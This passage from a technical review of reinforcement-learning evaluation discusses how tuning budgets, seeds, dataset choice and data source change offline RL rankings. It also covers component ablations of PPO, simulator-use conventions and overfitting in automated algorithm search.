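| Adroit (a robot hand) | 12 | people, cloned policies, trained policies | DT | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| PointMaze (a point moves through a maze) | 8 | a scripted controller | BCQ | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
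| MuJoCo robots | 28 | trained policies | IQL | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.02 |

Several of these leads are too uncertain to mean much. DT's IQM on Adroit is 0.75, with a 95% interval of 0.23 to 1.26. On the MuJoCo robots, which make up almost half of the continuous suite, seven of the ten algorithms score between 1.017 and 1.035, with intervals of about ±0.03 to ±0.05. ACT's lead on AntMaze is much more convincing. It scores 0.80 in the large maze with varied starts and goals, compared with 0.46 for ReBRAC and 0.32 for IQL.

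The scoring also suits algorithms that imitate their data, because both measures largely ignore very high scores and an algorithm gains little from doing far better than its data. On one dataset, collected by a pole-balancing policy that had trained for only 10,000 steps, BCQ, IQL and ReBRAC all scored 11.13 times the data's average return, while ACT scored 1.50 times. Researchers developed offline reinforcement learning partly to make this kind of improvement possible. A score of 11.13 would add about 0.2 to a plain mean over the 57 datasets, but it has almost no effect on either measure.

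On Atari, the results are:

| Algorithm | IQM | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered cloning | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| CQL | 0.91 | 0.23 |
| DT | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| BCQ | 0.05 | 0.83 |

Filtered cloning's lead over plain cloning is smaller than the uncertainty in either score, which is about ±0.1. Filtered cloning is almost the same algorithm as plain cloning when its filter keeps every episode, so after a long search it should rarely score lower. The data for each game come from one well-trained PPO policy, which is easy to copy. Datasets with both good and bad play might favour the other algorithms more. The published table covers 52 of the 57 games and omits Enduro, Montezuma's Revenge, Skiing, Solaris and Venture.

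CQL ranks last on the continuous tasks but third on Atari. To rule out a programming error, Omi and colleagues ran the original CQL code on every continuous collection except PointMaze, and it did about as well as their tuned version. Diffusion Policy also did badly overall. Its scores were competitive on many datasets, but it failed severely on others. Training it for 300 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 100 brought little improvement. The researchers caution against judging diffusion methods in general by this result, because large robot models use related methods inside much bigger, pretrained systems.

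Plain behavioral cloning ranks near the middle on JumpStart's continuous tasks, but it ranked near the bottom in the CORL results of Tarasov and colleagues. Tuning may have helped it, but JumpStart also uses different datasets and compares it with different algorithms.

The ranking covers particular versions of the algorithms. *ReBRAC-v2* (Tarasov and Katzschmann, 2026) keeps ReBRAC's basic design but replaces its policy network, enlarges its critics and removes the critic's penalty for actions that differ from those in the data. On ten categories of robot and puzzle tasks, the new version averages 74.8 points and the next-best method 52.3. The researchers tested their own algorithm after trying about 600 configurations on six of the tasks, so an independent test may find a smaller lead. Even so, JumpStart's score for the original ReBRAC is a poor guide to how the new version would perform.

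### How tuning changes the order

Omi and colleagues also ran the original programs for BCQ, CQL, DT, IQL and ReBRAC, with three seeds each, and compared them with their own tuned versions. BCQ beat IQL before tuning but lost to it afterwards, so a researcher who compared the two without tuning would have recommended the weaker one. However, the original and tuned versions differ in more than their settings, because the tuned versions run in different code and their scores come from the best of many trials.

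The JumpStart sweep is better evidence about the size of the tuning budget. Omi and colleagues used the ranking after all 200 or so trials as the reference and checked how many trials a shorter search would need to reach the same ranking.

| | Best score found | Agreement with the final ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous tasks | most of the gain comes in the first 25–50 trials | improves more slowly |
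| Atari | still rising at the end of the search | rises sharply in the first 10–25 trials, then stays fairly high |

For random search, 25 to 50 trials is a plausible figure. By the formula in the section on tuning, 25 random trials have a 72% chance of including one of the best 5% of configurations, and 50 trials have a 92% chance. But when several algorithms have similar scores, a small improvement to one of them late in tuning can still change their order. On the continuous tasks, a researcher can therefore have a good configuration for every algorithm and still not know which is best.

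Agreement with the final ranking has to rise towards 1 as the search gets longer, because the final ranking comes from the same trials. This would happen even if another 200 trials produced a different order. The curves are therefore good evidence that short searches are unreliable, but weaker evidence that 200 trials are enough.

### Configurations and seeds

Researchers can use extra runs to try more configurations or to repeat one configuration with new seeds. To compare variation across configurations with variation across seeds, Omi and colleagues divided the standard deviation of the scores by their mean for each of 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset. Scores varied more across configurations in 92% of the combinations, or 83% after they removed outlying configurations. Among the best quarter of configurations, the two kinds of variation were about equal.

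The sweep has roughly one run per configuration, so the variation "across configurations" also includes variation from the random seed. Selecting the best quarter also reduces the spread. If scores were normally distributed and the settings made no difference, the best quarter would still have only about half the standard deviation of the whole set. But these effects alone can't explain a share as high as 92%, and some of the ranges clearly include settings that ruin training.

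The practical advice seems sound, because training one poorly chosen configuration with 50 seeds gives a precise estimate of a bad score. A researcher with 55 runs would usually do better to try 50 configurations once each, then train the chosen one five more times with new seeds.

JumpStart similarly scores each algorithm on each dataset by averaging over the best quarter of its configurations. As a check, the team retrained the configuration at the 95th percentile with five seeds. On the continuous tasks, the two methods gave nearly identical IQMs and optimality gaps. Kendall's tau between their rankings was 0.94 by IQM and 0.83 by optimality gap, so about 3% and 8% of algorithm pairs, respectively, were in the opposite order.

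### Random suites and chosen suites

To test how much the choice of datasets affects the ranking, Omi and colleagues drew 2,000 random subsets of the 57 continuous datasets at each of four sizes and ranked the ten algorithms on every subset. They then counted the subsets where an algorithm other than ACT came first by both measures.

| Datasets in the subset | 10 | 12 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
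| Subsets with a different winner | 24.7% | 23.8% | 20.8% | 15.5% |

With 25 datasets, the share fell to about 10%. These rates count only subsets where both measures gave a different winner from the full suite, so the winner would differ more often in a study that reports a single measure.

A suite can also be chosen to favor a particular algorithm. Omi and colleagues searched their 8,000 random subsets and found one of 12 datasets where ACT came first by a margin, one of 10 where DT did and another of 12 where BCQ did. These are reasonable sizes for a published comparison, since the original Decision Transformer paper used 12 continuous datasets.

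The percentages in the table apply only if a researcher picks one suite at random, before seeing any results, and reports whatever comes out. If a researcher draws five independent suites of ten datasets, the chance that at least one has a winner other than ACT is 1 − 0.753⁵, or about 76%. A group may end up with a suite that suits its method without any dishonesty, by dropping the datasets on which the method "doesn't work yet".

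All these calculations assume that the full suite gives the correct ranking. But its 57 datasets are just a selection of what was available, and 28 of them involve MuJoCo robots, on which most algorithms score about the same. With fewer of those and more PointMaze tasks, BCQ might have ranked first on the full suite. A subset of 25 also contains almost half of the suite it is compared with, so some of the agreement is automatic. A new suite of 25 datasets from elsewhere would probably disagree with JumpStart more than 10% of the time.

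### Where the data came from

Earlier researchers had found that results on data from trained agents often don't hold for data from people. Omi and colleagues looked for similar differences among five sources of data: people (7 datasets), cloned policies (4), scripted controllers (8), trained policies (32), and trained policies combined with a planner (6). They ranked the algorithms on each source and compared every pair of rankings.

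The average tau between the rankings from two sources was 0.16 by optimality gap and 0.17 by IQM, which means that about 42% of the pairs of algorithms were in opposite orders. For random groups of the same sizes, tau was about 0.26, with about 37% of pairs in opposite orders. Small groups therefore explain much of the disagreement between sources, but not all of it.

The researchers correctly conclude that rankings transfer poorly between data sources, but the source may not be the reason. All eight scripted datasets use PointMaze tasks, all six planner datasets use AntMaze tasks, and 28 of the 32 datasets from trained policies use MuJoCo robots. Switching from scripted to planner data therefore also changes the task, from moving a point to walking on four legs.

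Adroit offers a cleaner test, because its four tasks each have data from three sources. These are the normalised scores on the task where the robot hand opens a door:

| Source | Filtered cloning | BCQ | DT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| Half cloned policies, half their training data | 0.71 | 0.15 | 1.23 | 0.06 |
| Trained policies | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.04 |

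The task is the same in every row, but ACT is far ahead with data from people, DT is far ahead with the cloned data, and all four do equally well with data from trained policies. So the source of the data can matter a great deal, at least on this task. The datasets may also differ in size (people provided only 25 demonstrations), so the cause could be the amount of data as well as the style of behaviour.

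### Better defaults from old sweeps

Few researchers can run 200 trials, so Omi and colleagues used their sweep to derive better default settings. For each algorithm, they pooled the best 10% of configurations from each training environment. The default is the median of the pooled values for each numerical hyperparameter and the most common value for each categorical one.

They tested these defaults for six algorithms on 25 environments in five rounds. In each round, they calculated the medians without the five test environments.

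| Settings | IQM | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|
| d3rlpy's defaults | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Transferred defaults | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Full tuning on the target | 0.93 | 0.27 |

By either measure, the transferred defaults achieve half the gain of full tuning without any trials on the new task. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the full-tuning score averages configurations that the team selected for doing well on that same task.

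d3rlpy's old defaults were surprisingly poor. For each environment, the researchers estimated the region where most of the good values of a hyperparameter lie. Depending on the algorithm, d3rlpy's defaults fell inside this region 33–63% of the time and the transferred defaults 61–83% of the time. A value drawn at random from the search range would have fallen inside it 52–63% of the time, so for some algorithms a random value was more likely to be in the region than d3rlpy's default.

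One set of defaults can't replace tuning, because the settings that matter vary by task. On the continuous tasks, the three most important hyperparameters accounted for 54–78% of an algorithm's measured sensitivity. For ACT, the most important was usually the learning rate, but on several tasks it was the number of actions the policy carries out before taking a new observation. For BCQ it was the discount factor, and for DT it was the network size. Omi and colleagues measured sensitivity by the rank correlation between a hyperparameter's value and the score. This measure would miss a hyperparameter that works best in the middle of its range and badly at both ends.

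### Recommending three algorithms

Because no algorithm is best on every dataset, Omi and colleagues trained a model to recommend three of the ten algorithms for a new dataset. The model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs are properties a user would know in advance, such as episode length, the number of observations and actions, the spread of the returns and the source of the data.

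The researchers tested the model by removing every dataset from one family of environments (all the Hoppers, for instance), training it on the rest and having it recommend algorithms for the missing datasets. They compared its recommendations with those of a simple rule that always picks the three algorithms with the best average scores.

| | Simple rule | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets where the winner is among the three | 47% | 63% |
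| Share of the true top three recommended | 41% | 49% |
| Score lost by trying only these three | 0.091 | 0.030 |

The model's three picks included the winner on 36 of the 57 datasets, and the simple rule's three picks included it on 27. Three random picks would include it on about 17. The 95% interval for the reduction in lost score runs from 0.011 to 0.130, so the improvement is probably real but could be small. The user still has to train and test three algorithms to benefit.

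The source of the data was the most useful property for predicting the winner, but it nearly identifies the collection a dataset belongs to, so the researchers also tested the random forest on sources it had never seen. It picked the winner on 16 of 25 datasets, compared with eight for the simple rule and seven for a similar model that had done slightly better in the main test. This result supports the random forest, but the team chose that model partly because of it, so a test on entirely new datasets would be more reliable.

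### Scores from the best quarter

The average score of the best quarter of configurations is steadier than the score of the single best run, but it mixes how well an algorithm can do with how easy it is to tune. Suppose that 20 of algorithm X's 200 configurations score 1 and the rest score 0, while every configuration of Y scores 0.5. The best quarter contains 50 configurations, so X averages 20/50 = 0.4 and ranks below Y. Yet a user who could run 50 trials would almost certainly find one of X's good configurations and prefer X.

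JumpStart's ranking also depends partly on the ranges its designers chose for each algorithm's hyperparameters. If they had searched X's hyperparameters over a range half as wide, centred on the good values, 40 of the 200 configurations might have scored 1, and X's average would have been 0.8. Omi and colleagues have released every policy with its score and settings, so others can recalculate the ranking from the best run, the best tenth or a narrower range.

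### Tuning in the test environment

Omi and colleagues chose the configurations by their scores in the same environment where they ranked the algorithms, although offline learning is meant to avoid costly or dangerous trial and error. With 200 configurations and 100 test episodes each, every algorithm had about 20,000 episodes of trial and error on each dataset. Anyone who could run that many trials, in a hospital for example, would have much less need for offline learning.

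*A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) points out that many papers in the field do this without saying so. It proposes stating how many test episodes each algorithm may use. In its comparison on nine datasets, no algorithm did consistently well, though ReBRAC and IQL led most often.

The number of tests allowed can decide the ranking. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, took published results on Hopper and calculated the average best return when a user can test only a few randomly chosen policies:

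| Policies tested | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1,794 | 2,057 | 2,179 | 2,179 | 2,179 | 2,179 |
| CQL | 1,773 | 1,954 | 2,072 | 2,161 | 2,391 | 2,832 |

Cloning is ahead with up to four tests, and CQL is ahead with eight or more. Cloning had only three configurations, so its score can't rise after the third test. The better choice of algorithm therefore depends on how many policies a user can test. JumpStart's score for the best quarter is closer to what a user would get by testing 30 policies than by testing one.

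Even a test in the real environment can mislead if it is short. Jackson and colleagues trained many ReBRAC policies on Hopper and found that some were mediocre on average but had a few exceptionally good episodes. When they tested each policy for one episode, adding more policies at first made the final choice worse, because a lucky episode from one of these erratic policies became more likely. JumpStart's 100 episodes per policy largely avoid this problem, but few users of offline learning could run so many.

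### Frozen policies and further learning

JumpStart tests each policy at the end of offline training. Many users would let the policy keep learning after deployment, and the policy that performs best without further training is not always the best starting point. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies for a simulated swimmer with ReBRAC and another offline algorithm, then continued training them online. Some improved, some stalled, and others improved at first and then got worse; changing only the random seed could change the outcome.

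*An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025) reports that methods for this further training, which had done well on standard offline datasets, were largely ineffective when the data came from an agent's own earlier online learning.

These results are partly predictable. Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, argue that during further training an agent should stay close to its trained policy if that policy is better than the behaviour in the dataset, and should keep learning from the dataset if the behaviour there is better. They tested this on 63 combinations of dataset and offline algorithm. The prediction was right in 43 of the 55 cases where one was clearly better, but in only two of the eight where they were about equal.

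JumpStart's scores could help with that choice, since they measure how a policy compares with its data. They can't help with choosing between PPO and SAC for learning from scratch, because neither is among the ten algorithms tested. Learning online also requires exploration, which JumpStart's policies never had to do.

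## From a ranking to an explanation or a prediction

In Keng and colleagues' 2019 table, PPO scores 2,388 on Humanoid and A2C scores 99. A reader can't tell from these two scores why PPO did so much better, or whether it would also beat A2C on another robot.

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed beyond two averages |
|---|---|---|
| A scored higher than B here | PPO beat A2C on Humanoid | enough seeds, comparable tuning, an interval for the difference |
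| A scored higher because of component C | PPO won because it clips its updates | runs of the same program with and without C, retuned each time |
| A will do better on a new task | PPO will beat A2C on a warehouse robot | results on tasks that nobody used to design or tune either algorithm |

Each claim can hold without the others. JumpStart's recommender, for instance, predicts which algorithm will win on a new dataset but doesn't explain why.

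*Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reviews 107 papers that criticise how machine-learning researchers evaluate their methods, and divides the problems into failures of internal and external validity. A result has internal validity if it is sound on the benchmark itself, and lacks it when, for example, implementations differ or the older method gets less tuning. A result has external validity if it carries over to other problems. The paper treats a wrong explanation, such as crediting PPO's lead over TRPO to its objective, as a failure of internal validity. The first two claims in the table therefore depend on internal validity, and the third depends on both.

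### Adding PPO's changes one at a time

A shared codebase makes explanations easier to test, because a researcher can switch on one component without changing the rest of the program. *A2C is a special case of PPO* (Huang, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2022) lists seven differences between the two algorithms. PPO uses a different optimiser, collects longer batches, estimates advantages differently, makes several passes over each batch in small pieces, rescales the advantages, clips the policy objective and clips the value loss.

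Some of these components affect one another by construction. If PPO makes a single update on the whole batch, the new and old policies are still identical when it calculates the update. The ratio $\rho$ between their action probabilities is then exactly 1, so there is nothing to clip, and the gradient is

$$\nabla(\rho A) = \frac{\nabla \pi(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)}\,A = \nabla \log \pi(a|s)\,A$$

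which is A2C's gradient. Huang and colleagues checked this in Stable Baselines3 by matching all seven settings on CartPole. After 3,000 steps, the two programs had produced the same network. They conclude that papers comparing PPO with A2C have in effect compared two sets of PPO hyperparameters.

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of three changes explains PPO's lead over Actor-Critic: reusing each batch for several passes, clipping, or rescaling the advantages. Turning each change on or off gives eight versions of the program, shown here with invented returns.

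| Version | Return | Adding one at a time | Every combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor-Critic | 100 | run | run |
| + reuse | 60 | run | run |
| + clipping | 100 | run | same as Actor-Critic |
| + rescaling | 120 | run | run |
| + reuse and clipping | 200 | | run |
| + reuse and rescaling | 90 | | run |
| + clipping and rescaling | 120 | | same as rescaling alone |
| + all three | 240 | | run |

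On its own, reuse lowers the score by 40 points, clipping has no effect and rescaling adds 20 points, but together the three changes add 140. Removing a single change from the full version lowers the score by 120 points for reuse, 150 for clipping and 40 for rescaling. These losses add up to 310 points, more than twice the 140-point gain.

The reason is that reuse and clipping interact. In this example, reuse is harmful until clipping limits how far the policy can move. The size of the interaction is

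$$S_{\text{both}} - S_{\text{reuse}} - S_{\text{clipping}} + S_{\text{neither}} = 200 - 60 - 100 + 100 = 140$$

and it would be zero if the two effects simply added up. The pattern is realistic, since Andrychowicz and colleagues found that more reuse of data can help PPO but hurt a plainer policy-gradient method.

With 11 robots and ten seeds per version, the two designs need these numbers of runs:

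| Design | Three components | All seven differences |
|---|---|---|
| Adding one at a time | 4 versions, 440 runs | 8 versions, 880 runs |
| Every combination | 8 versions, 880 runs | 128 versions, 14,080 runs |

The three components above would need only 660 runs, because two of the eight versions duplicate others. Trying 20 configurations of each version, with one seed per robot, would triple every figure. Without that tuning, a drop in performance from reuse might only mean that the old learning rate was too high for several passes.

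Testing every combination uses runs efficiently because all eight versions help to estimate each component's average effect, four with the component and four without. If scores vary equally in every version, ten seeds per version (80 runs on one robot) estimate that average as precisely as 40 seeds per version (160 runs) would estimate an effect in the one-at-a-time design. But when components interact strongly, the average effect can be misleading, and the researcher has to look at the separate combinations.

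Most published tests of components are simpler than this. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combined six improvements to DQN and then removed each in turn. Removing prioritised replay or multi-step rewards lowered the agent's median score over 57 Atari games the most. *Revisiting Rainbow* (Obando-Ceron and Castro, 2020) also added each component to plain DQN, using four small control tasks and five miniature Atari games. The combination was still the best overall, but the effect of each component varied between environments. An explanation that holds for Rainbow's median score may therefore be wrong for a particular game.

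### Testing how an algorithm works

Removing clipping from an algorithm can show that clipping matters, but not how it helps. To test the explanation that clipping stops the policy from changing too fast, a researcher should also measure how fast the policy changes with and without it. Jordan and colleagues call this kind of experiment "scientific testing". It aims to learn how an algorithm works, while benchmarking aims to rank algorithms. They recommend it partly because their seed simulation had shown how much computation a reliable ranking can require. A researcher can choose a question about one algorithm to fit almost any amount of available computation.

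They also surveyed 144 papers on reinforcement learning from NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference, after excluding theoretical papers. Of the 144, 131 (91%) compared the performance of different methods, 51 (35%) tested how an algorithm works, and 73 (51%) varied a component or a hyperparameter. Many experiments in the last category are also attempts at explanation. If both of the last two categories are counted as explanation, between 51% and 86% of the papers tried to explain something, depending on how much the categories overlap.

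As an example, Jordan and colleagues studied two ways of exploring on a small grid divided into four rooms. One goal, ten steps from the start, is worth 5 points, and another, 17 steps away, is worth 10. The agent learns with SARSA. One way of exploring adds a bonus to the reward, with weight $\beta$. It works like the pseudo-count bonus on Atari, but uses exact counts of how often the agent has taken each action in each square. The other starts each episode in a square the agent has already visited, favouring those it has visited least. The researchers ran each version 100 times and measured more than the return:

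- With a large bonus ($\beta = 5$), the agent practically ignored the goals until the bonus had shrunk. With a small one, it settled for the nearer goal and was unlikely to explore further.
- Agents that combined restarts with the bonus spent more time in the far room than agents with the bonus alone, whatever the size of the bonus and however often moves went astray.
- Restarts improved the policy over more of the grid, measured by the distance between the policy's values and the best possible ones in every square. No method came close to the best values everywhere.

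The finding about the bonus is the most useful because it helps explain why a bonus tuned for one game can fail in another. The size of the bonus has to suit the rewards the agent will meet. The result for the far room is less surprising, because an agent that often starts in rarely visited squares will spend more time in them. On Atari, an agent can only estimate its counts, and the researchers accept that errors in these estimates need separate tests.

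They also suggest a design for tasks so large that only one full run is possible. The researcher pauses training and saves the state, then trains briefly from that state with each exploration method and measures the effect. This can show how the methods differ at that point in training, but one run can't show whether the difference would recur with another seed.

*Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) extends the argument to the whole field. It proposes that researchers judge a paper by its idea and by experiments designed for that idea, and give less weight to small gains in benchmark scores.

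### Predicting results on new tasks

Pablo Samuel Castro argues in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that predictions are hard partly because an algorithm's published description and the program that earned its score deal with somewhat different problems. Papers define algorithms for a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a task in which the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. A single Atari screen is not such a state because it doesn't show which way a ball is moving, so programmers stack several screens. They also skip frames, leave out joystick positions that do nothing, and limit the size of rewards.

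Castro trained DQN on Atari games with five seeds and varied choices such as the number of stacked and skipped frames, the set of actions, and whether losing a life ends an episode. Each of these could have a large effect on the score. By default, losing a life ends the episode in CleanRL and Stable Baselines3 but not in Dopamine or Gymnasium. To predict whether DQN will work on a new problem, we need to know which of these choices its success on Atari depended on.

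Castro makes six recommendations:

1. State how the code corresponds to the mathematical problem.
2. Report the discount factors used in training and in scoring, and score every algorithm with the same one.
3. Explain why the length of training suits the research question.
4. Tune on one set of games and compare algorithms on another.
5. Pay less attention to averages and analyse each game.
6. Prefer benchmarks that are well understood, varied, easy to extend and not designed by the experimenters themselves.

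To support the advice against averages, Castro compared DQN with Rainbow on different subsets of Atari games. Which one had the higher interquartile mean depended on the subset. Someone with one task in mind would learn more from knowing which kinds of games Rainbow loses on than from knowing its average score.

But chance also affects results on single games the most. With five seeds per game and dozens of games, a researcher who looks for patterns will find some that are due only to chance. A pattern found this way is a hypothesis that needs testing on other tasks. Suppose exploration bonuses seem to help only where rewards are rare. The researcher could name ten untried tasks with rare rewards, predict that agents with the bonus will score higher on them than agents without it, and then train both. If the bonus made no difference and the tasks were independent, agents with the bonus would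 score higher on at least nine of the ten only about 1% of the time.

The outcome of such tests often depends on how similar the problems are. Liao and colleagues cite ResNets, a type of image-recognition network that beat an older type on the large ImageNet collection and then on a smaller one called CIFAR-10. But networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet did not tend to do better on chest X-rays. Few papers gather enough evidence to tell these cases apart. In a random sample of 103 machine-learning papers, more than 65% evaluated their methods on three datasets or fewer.

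### Solving a simulator or standing in for reality

Whether a score predicts anything useful also depends on what the researcher let the algorithm do in the simulator. *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* (Vandergrift, Elelimy and White, 2026), a position paper published at ICML, argues that these two purposes call for different rules. An engineer who wants the best controller for a simulated water plant, or the strongest Go player, is trying to solve the simulator. Other researchers use a simulator as a proxy, to find out how an algorithm would learn once deployed in a real plant.

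| | Solving a simulator | Proxy for learning in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the environment | as many as help | one |
| Jumping to a chosen state | allowed | not allowed |
| Bad hyperparameters | cost only computing time | cost real rewards |
| Suitable score | the best policy found, and the computation used | the reward collected while learning |

The same run can look good when judged by its best policy and bad when judged by its performance throughout learning. Vandergrift and colleagues trained PPO for 50 million steps with 20 seeds, and its performance rose and later collapsed. Someone who only needs to solve the simulator could save the best policy and ignore the collapse, but an agent that kept learning while controlling a plant would control it badly after the collapse.

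They also tested PQN, a recent algorithm known for its speed, on a miniature version of the game Asterix. With 128 copies of the game, it learned quickly. With one copy, it took much longer, and its score also fell unless they lengthened each batch to keep the amount of data per update the same. A company that chose PQN for its published speed could be disappointed when it moved to a single machine.

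Ignoring the distinction can also waste an advantage. On Mountain Car, the researchers let PPO start some episodes near the goal during its first 2 million steps, then trained it normally for another 2 million. It ended with a better policy than PPO without this help. The researchers used their knowledge of where the goal was to choose the starting positions, so the gain could be smaller on a less well understood task.

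By these rules, SLM Lab's Atari results are mainly evidence about solving simulators. PPO trained on 16 copies of each game, and the developers could discard any configuration that did badly. This weakens any inference about how the algorithms would perform on a robot that has to learn on its own in a factory, though it doesn't make the comparison wrong.

The boundary is less sharp in practice than in the table. A firm with 50 identical robots could train one learner on data from all of them, which resembles training on parallel copies. Vandergrift and colleagues exclude such cases by defining deployment as a single environment. They also set aside the common practice of training a policy in a realistic simulator and then moving it to a real machine. In the simulated phase, the engineer does need an algorithm that is good at solving simulators. They mainly ask authors to state which purpose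 they have and keep to its rules. Jiang (2025), in *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL*, had already complained that researchers conflate two roles of simulators, "digital twin" and "vibe simulator".

### Why run benchmarks at all

None of these critics wants to abolish benchmarks. Jordan and colleagues would keep them as "sanity or scaling checks", to show that an idea still works outside a small, controlled experiment. A result from a grid of four rooms needs such a check.

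Benchmarks also help reveal bugs. Keng and colleagues presented their scores on 77 environments partly to show that their implementations were correct. A good score on one task is weak evidence of that, but a mistake is more likely to show up across a varied set of tasks.

Benchmarks can also supply strong baselines for new methods. Without them, researchers can report progress by beating a weak version of an old algorithm. Liao and colleagues describe several fields in which well-tuned simple methods matched or beat newer ones. In robot control, for example, a slightly modified random search outperformed many deep reinforcement-learning algorithms on MuJoCo tasks.

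Benchmarks are most useful for refuting general claims. One reliable loss is enough to disprove the claim that an algorithm is better on every task, which no list of wins can prove. Taïga and colleagues similarly tested exploration bonuses, which had looked like a general advance, and found that they did not beat occasional random actions on most other hard games. That result is reason enough to stop expecting the bonuses to work everywhere, even without knowing why they failed. This defence of benchmarks is convincing for large, repeated differences, but it doesn't support calling one algorithm better because its average is 2% higher.

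### Algorithms designed by automated search

A suite becomes a weaker test when a program searches for algorithms that score well on it. In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite parts of SAC, PPO and DQN to maximize average return on each task over three fixed seeds. Each search screened about 230 programs in short runs and trained the best five in full. The winners beat their starting programs on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm. For SAC, the median gain was 39.8% over the team's own version but only 2.6% when the search began from stronger open-source code, and six of the nine gains over the open-source code were within the variation between seeds. The team retrained the winners before reporting their scores, but used the same three seeds on nearly every task. It also tested four winning SAC programs on eight held-out locomotion tasks each, and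 they beat the team's own baseline on seven, seven, six and two of them. These results are reasonable evidence that some of the changes are useful on other tasks. The scores on the original tasks are weaker evidence, because the search kept whatever scored well there, including programs that were lucky or suited only that task.

Liao and colleagues report that a decade of reuse caused little or no overfitting on popular benchmarks such as ImageNet. But those tests contain thousands of examples, and most of the evidence comes from classification. A search that compares hundreds of programs by three runs each on Hopper is far more likely to select one that scored well by chance. Its designers can guard against this by keeping some seeds and whole families of tasks out of the search, and by replacing those seeds and tasks once their results have influenced the next round.
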